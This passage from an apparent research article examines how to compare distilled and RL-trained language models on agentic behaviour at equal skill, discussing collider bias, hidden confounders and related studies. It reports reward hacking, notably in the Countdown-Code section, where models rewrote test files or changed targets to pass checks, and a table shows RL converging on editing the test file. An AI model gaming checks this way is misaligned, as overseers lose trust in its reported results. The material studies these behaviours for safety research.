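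The researchers can guard against this by settling the details before they run the agentic test. They can measure skill at every checkpoint, find the common range, fix the levels at which they will compare the students, and choose one summary figure. The average gap across the common range is a reasonable choice, and in the invented example it is 3.4 points. If the gap varies as much as it does there, from 0 to 7.3 points, the average hides the most interesting part of the result, so they should also publish the full curve.

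The same rule applies to choosing the checkpoint used as the finished model. Developers often choose it by its benchmark score, as Mistral's team did for its distilled student, and that may be harmless for a study of skill. It becomes a problem if they also looked at safety tests before choosing, because their choice then affects the behaviour the comparison is meant to measure. Researchers who train their own students can avoid this by fixing the length of each run in advance. Those who use released models should ask how the developers chose the final version.

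## What a difference at equal skill does and does not show

All the ways of matching compare models by skill, which is a result of training. Comparing only equally skilled models can therefore produce a difference in behaviour that the training method did not cause, and better measurement can't fix this.

### How matching can create a gap

The problem arises even in randomized experiments, as Piccininni and Stensrud (2026) explain in *Effects Conditional on Post-Treatment Events Generated by Independent Mechanisms*. They imagine a trial that randomly assigns people to plastic surgery or no treatment and compares their quality of life six months later. Some patients die from the surgery, so the researchers can compare only survivors. If surgery mostly kills people in poor health, its survivors were healthier than the untreated group from the start, and they may report a better life even if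 the operation did nothing for them. Statisticians call this collider bias because two causes, surgery and health, both influence survival, which the researchers hold fixed.

A hidden factor can also affect both a training run's skill and its agentic rate. In an invented example, half the runs under each method happen to pick up a habit of trying many alternatives before giving up. The habit adds 10 points of skill and raises the agentic rate from 10% to 20%. Distillation gives 10 points more skill than RL, but the training method has no effect on the agentic rate.

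| Run | Skill | Agentic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, without the habit | 60 | 10% |
| Distilled, with the habit | 70 | 20% |
| RL-trained, without the habit | 50 | 10% |
| RL-trained, with the habit | 60 | 20% |

Both methods average 15%, so the total effect is zero. Researchers who match runs at a skill of 60 will compare a distilled run without the habit to an RL run with it, and find a gap of 10 points. The RL run reached the distilled student's skill by luck, and the same luck changed its behaviour. Unlike regression to the mean, this bias remains even if the researchers measure skill perfectly.

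Besides luck, the choice of training tasks could be a hidden cause. An RL run may catch up because its developers gave it easier tasks, and if those tasks also had weaker checkers, the model had more chances to learn exploits.

### Equal by selection and equal by design

The researchers in the example searched finished runs for a pair with equal scores. They could instead adjust one recipe until its runs match the other's in average skill, then compare every run. Suppose longer training adds 10 points of skill to each RL run and changes nothing else. The RL runs would then reach 60 and 70, like the distilled ones, and both groups would have an agentic rate of 15%. The researchers would correctly find no direct effect, because they didn't select runs by their results.

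Equalizing skill takes several runs of each recipe, and the adjustment may change behaviour in other ways. Longer RL might itself make a model more or less agentic, as the rise and fall in agentic behaviour during the OLMo-3 run suggests. It therefore helps to equalize skill in two ways, for example with longer RL in one experiment and a weaker teacher in another, and check that the gap in behaviour is similar.

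If researchers do select models by skill, the matched difference equals the direct effect only under certain assumptions:

$$\text{DE}(s) = E[\,Y \mid \text{RL}, S = s\,] - E[\,Y \mid \text{distilled}, S = s\,]$$

The right-hand side is the measured gap between models whose skill $S$ happens to be $s$. It equals the left-hand side only if the following holds.

- Both students start from the same base model, and nothing else that affects behaviour determines which method a run receives.
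- No unmeasured cause affects both skill and the agentic rate.
- The method doesn't change any common cause of skill and the agentic rate. RL would break this assumption if it made a model more persistent and persistence raised both.
- The skill score covers every skill that the agentic test requires.
- Both methods produce models with skill $s$, and it doesn't matter how a model reached that level.

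Researchers can relax the second assumption by measuring the common causes and comparing only models that match on them. In the invented example, recording the habit would show that the match is bad but wouldn't provide a better one, because no distilled run has both the same skill and the same habit as an RL run.

Piccininni and Stensrud describe a case where the hidden cause needs no measuring. It applies to a yes-or-no event, such as surviving a trial, when the treatment affects the event through a mechanism unrelated to the other causes. In the surgery example, this would hold if the only fatal risk were a rare genetic reaction to the anaesthetic that had nothing to do with general health. The probability of survival for someone with hidden characteristics $u$ is then a product:

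$$P(\text{survive} \mid \text{treatment}, u) = f(\text{treatment}) \times g(u)$$

The treatment lowers everyone's chance of survival by the same proportion, so the survivors in both groups have the same mix of hidden characteristics.

The equivalent event for a training run would be reaching a skill threshold. Suppose that 80% of distilled runs with the habit reach it and 40% of those without. If RL halves both figures, two-thirds of the successful runs have the habit under either method, and the comparison is fair. If RL instead subtracts 30 points from both, five-sixths of the successful RL runs have the habit, compared with two-thirds of the successful distilled runs. With the agentic rates above, that difference alone produces a gap of 1.7 points.

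A hardware fault that ends more RL runs than distillation runs because RL runs last longer might satisfy the product rule, but ordinary luck in RL probably does not. GRPO learns nothing from a question that the model always fails, so early luck affects how much the model can learn later, and the effects of method and luck interact.

### Testing the assumptions

The objection shows that a matched gap isn't automatically a direct effect, but the direct effect is still worth estimating. A developer may want to know how agentic a model trained with RL will be once better recipes close the skill gap with distillation, and they can't learn this from the total effect at today's skill levels. Piccininni and Stensrud consider a direct effect of little practical use when it depends on an impossible intervention, such as preventing every death in a trial. Developers, however, routinely raise models'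 skill. Because they do so in many ways, the last assumption in the list is the hardest to defend.

Researchers can test for a hidden common cause within a single method by training one group of runs with an identical recipe and another group for longer. They then check whether a gain in skill from luck changes the agentic rate as much as an equal gain from longer training. In the invented example, the habit would be exposed because 10 points of skill from luck raise the agentic rate by 10 percentage points, while 10 points from longer training don't change it.

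Researchers can also calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a gap. If a habit raises the agentic rate by $\delta$, and the share of matched runs with the habit differs between the methods by $\Delta$, the habit alone produces a gap of $\delta\Delta$. To explain the 7.3-point gap in the earlier checkpoint example, a habit that adds 10 points would have to be 73 percentage points more common among the RL runs. That is possible with only one run per method, because the RL run may have the habit and the distilled run may not. With eight runs per method, it would be very unlikely unless the matching itself selected for the habit.

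### What equal skill leaves unequal

Even when the assumptions hold, a difference between models at equal skill could come from the training tasks, answer length, distance from the base model, or habits copied from the teacher.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of method. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), two models, each already trained to have a particular character, went through either ordinary coding RL or RL on exploitable tasks. On ImpossibleBench's short programming problems, their exploit rates were 52% and 13% after RL on exploitable tasks, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary coding RL. Ordinary coding RL also raised one model's rate of lying on an honesty test from 18.6% to 25.2%. A gap between a distilled and an RL-trained student may therefore reflect the tasks that the developers chose.

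Answer length can also be a poor guide to skill. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student whose accuracy rose by 5.2 points even though 99.4% of its answers reached the 8,000-token limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Its teacher reached the limit only 2.1% of the time. In an agentic test with a similar limit, such a student would often run out of tokens before it could act, so it would look less agentic for a reason unrelated to disposition. This result comes from on-policy distillation with one particular teacher, and a student of another teacher gained 16.2 points with no severe repetition.

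*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) summarizes earlier work on distance from the base model, in which GRPO changed a model's parameters mildly, while supervised training could overwrite earlier skills. Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting fit this. A distilled student may lose more of any caution the starting model had, but it may also lose more of that model's bad habits, so it is unclear whether this would raise or lower the agentic rate.

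### Habits copied from the teacher

In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for copied habits among the steps a task does not require. They ran 18 models on simulated customer-service tasks. They counted a tool as mandatory for a task if every successful model used it, and as optional otherwise. They measured how often two models made the same choice about whether to use an optional tool.

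Models that solve the same tasks can still differ greatly in how they work. On tasks that both models being compared solved, Kimi-K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had an agreement score of 0.661 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-5 had a score of 0.196 with Claude. In one request to exchange an item, Claude and Kimi-K2 both began by looking up the customer by email, but GPT-5 did not.

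Yang and colleagues suspect that Kimi-K2 inherited these habits from Claude, but they have no record of its training data, and some of their figures are evidence against this. On tasks that both models failed, Kimi-K2 agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (0.387) than with Claude (0.355). Across all tasks, a version of Kimi-K2 without extended reasoning agreed with Claude on 70.2% of optional choices, slightly less than GPT-5 did (71.3%).

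Their controlled experiment is better evidence that distillation can pass on habits. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 of Claude's task transcripts. On a score of how similarly two models use tools, the student's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which had not taught it, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) studied a coding agent distilled from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that it had inherited its teacher's full range of actions. The student shared nearly as many of its teacher's patterns of tool use when it failed (19.3%) as when it succeeded (20.4%).

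Distillation can also change behaviour unrelated to tools. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each of 135 categories of behaviour, one language model proposed a difference between the two models' answers, and another tested the proposal on new prompts without being told which model had written which answer. About 108 of the 135 differences passed this test, compared with 41 when the intervention was an edit to the model's stored knowledge. The study did not include an RL-trained student, which might have changed just as much.

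None of these habits is agentic in the relevant sense, since an extra customer lookup breaks no rule. But a student that copies its teacher's optional steps could plausibly also copy a tendency to get around obstacles.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering training data by content may not control what a student inherits, because in subliminal learning a student acquires a teacher's trait from text that seems unrelated to the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. So a Qwen student of DeepSeek-R1 should be less exposed to this effect than a student that learns from an RL-trained version of its own base model, as the student in Kim and colleagues' nearly matched pair does.

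### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problems of matching on skill by changing one part of the training data. The models had to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each problem came as two files, one for the solution and one with the test that checked it, and the model could edit both. A model could earn the training reward by solving the problem, or by rewriting the test or changing the target. The researchers counted an exploit whenever the test passed but the original problem was unsolved.

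They first trained eight instruction-tuned models by RL alone, and only two learned to exploit. For the models that had not, they then tried distillation on traces from OpenAI's o4-mini before RL. They kept only traces that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. Of the 15,599 remaining traces, about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, had passed by an exploit.

After distillation alone, the models almost never exploited. During RL, several began exploiting within 100 steps, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an exploit rate of 96.3% in the final test. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

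When the researchers removed the exploit traces and repeated the training on the Qwen model, its exploit rate stayed near zero throughout RL. It also solved about 78% of problems without exploits, the highest share of any condition. The training method was the same with and without the traces, so the traces must have caused the difference.

A matched comparison of the distilled versions of these models with the versions trained by RL alone would have found almost no exploits in either group. The difference appeared only when the distilled models went through RL, which developers often add. A distilled student's low exploit rate on agentic tasks therefore doesn't show how it will behave after more training.

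Imitation may also have taught the models a particular exploit. The Qwen model trained with both stages rewrote the test, while a smaller Qwen model trained by RL alone changed the target number. However, the two models differ in size as well as training.

Distilling on honest traces might even make a model exploit less often. That smaller model exploited about 60% of the time after RL alone. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues first distilled 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 traces, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. The Qwen2.5-3B model's exploit rate in RL then levelled off at about 19% when 5% of its traces were exploits, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were. If these are the same model and the runs are otherwise comparable, the mostly honest traces reduced its exploit rate.

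The exploits also appeared outside the arithmetic game. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of passing solutions that a language-model monitor classified as exploits rose from 3% to 38% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the models were small, and the exploits were visible edits made in a single reply. The study doesn't cover long agent tasks or hidden exploits.

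### Strategies that work and strategies that teachers show

A theory from October 2026 helps to explain why the same loophole can affect the two methods differently. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, treat a model as choosing a strategy for a problem and then carrying it out. A strategy is valid on a problem if it can lead to an answer that the checker accepts. For a new problem $x'$, each strategy $z$ gets a score from the training problems $x_1$ to $x_n$:

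$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x', x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\,z \text{ is valid on } x_i\,]$$

Here $c(x', x_i)$ measures how closely the model's internal features for the two problems overlap, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the strategy is valid on $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL, run to convergence, keeps the highest-scoring strategies in the same proportions as in the base model. For imitation, the indicator is 1 only if the teacher's trace for $x_i$ used the strategy. RL thus amplifies every strategy that works on the training problems, whereas imitation reinforces only those in the traces.

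Exploits don't appear in the theory, but its formula has a clear implication for them. Suppose a new problem is equally similar to each of 100 training problems.

| Strategy | Problems where it passes the check | Problems where the teacher used it |
|---|---|---|
| Work through the algebra | 60 | 30 |
| Search systematically | 90 | 69 |
| Edit the test file | 100 | 1 |

RL would converge on editing the test file, because that passes on every problem and no honest strategy does. Imitation would converge on systematic search. If the checker protected the test file, editing it would never pass, and RL would converge on search too.

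This fits the 96.3% exploit rate in Countdown-Code, but most models there did not exploit under RL alone. The theory covers training that runs to convergence, where every strategy has some chance of being tried. In practice, a model that never edits the test during training gets no reward for doing so. A few exploit traces might raise the chance of such an edit enough for RL to find and amplify the strategy.

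The proof also requires training problems whose internal features don't overlap, and a winner-takes-all outcome that real training only approaches. Cheng and colleagues checked part of the argument on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model, using 240 questions with 16 answers each. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 answers. None of the questions tested agentic behaviour.

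### Four possible results

Researchers who compare two students at equal compute and again at equal skill can find a gap or no gap each time, which gives four possible combinations of results. "No gap" here means that an equivalence test ruled out a gap large enough to matter.

| | Gap at equal skill | No gap at equal skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at equal compute | The method probably affects behaviour by routes other than skill | The method probably affects behaviour through skill |
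| No gap at equal compute | A skill gap may be hiding a direct effect | Neither comparison shows an effect of the method |

If the gap between the two methods shrinks from 10 points at equal compute to 3 at equal skill, most of the original gap came through skill. If the gap changes sign, the method that looks more agentic at equal compute has the less agentic disposition.

If distilled and reinforcement-learned models differ at equal compute but not at equal skill, the difference still matters to a developer choosing between the methods today, but someone forecasting future models should expect it to shrink as the skill gap closes.

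When the gap appears only at equal skill, the RL-trained student may have a higher disposition that is masked by its lower skill, as in the earlier example of skill-limited exploits. If a better recipe raised its skill to the distilled student's 0.70, its rate would rise from 18% to 28%. But this result needs the most checking, because collider bias can produce the same pattern, as it did in the hidden habit example.

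If neither comparison shows a gap, the method may not affect agentic behaviour at the levels tested. Or the test may rarely give a model a reason to take an unrequested step, or both students may have become equally agentic by different routes.

### Why the absence of a gap does not clear RL

Suppose a base model takes unrequested steps in 2% of episodes, RL raises this to 10%, and a distilled student copies its teacher's behaviour completely. The RL-trained student and the teacher, which also went through RL, both have a rate of 10%, so the distilled student does too. The gap between the two students at equal skill is zero, although RL caused all of the increase in both.

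The comparison shows only that RL and imitation of an RL-trained teacher lead to the same rate. To find out whether RL is responsible, researchers need a third student, distilled from a teacher that had no RL. In this example its rate would be 2%, and the 8-point difference between the two distilled students would measure the effect of using an RL-trained teacher. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point about skill. It argues that comparisons of supervised training and RL must state where the demonstrations came from, or they can confuse the effect of optimizing for reward with the effect of better examples.

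A strong teacher that was not trained with RL is hard to find. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies exploits that emerge during RL, uses starting models from late 2024 because major developers began including RL in their standard training after DeepSeek-R1. RL that a starting model had already received could interact with the exploits or mask them. The same concern applies to teachers, so the third student would probably have to learn from an older, weaker model. Researchers could then match all three only at a fairly low level of skill.

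The teacher may also have had much more RL than the RL-trained student. The distilled student could then be more agentic at equal skill, and researchers might wrongly conclude that imitation is the riskier method.

### The missing study

Four searches of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no study that compares distilled and RL-trained students on agentic behaviour at matched skill. The searches did not cover news, blogs or forums, so less formal work may exist. Each of the closest studies lacks part of this comparison.

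| Study | Distilled student | RL-trained student | Behaviour measured | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | none | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | exploits in agent tasks | close to DeepSeek-V3's, but not by design |
| Khalifa and colleagues | yes, and then RL | yes, RL alone | exploits in a coding game | not matched |
| Yang and colleagues | yes | none | optional tool choices | not matched for the distilled student |
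| Cheng and colleagues | yes | yes, from the same starting models | none that is agentic | not matched |
| Alparslan and colleagues | only as a stage before RL | yes, after that stage | instrumental reasoning in text | not measured |

The missing comparison is also hard to run in practice. Yang and colleagues wanted to check their method on the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, since the teacher of these models is publicly known, but the models solved too few of the customer-service tasks to analyse their behaviour. Anyone running the comparison would probably have to train both students on agent tasks first.
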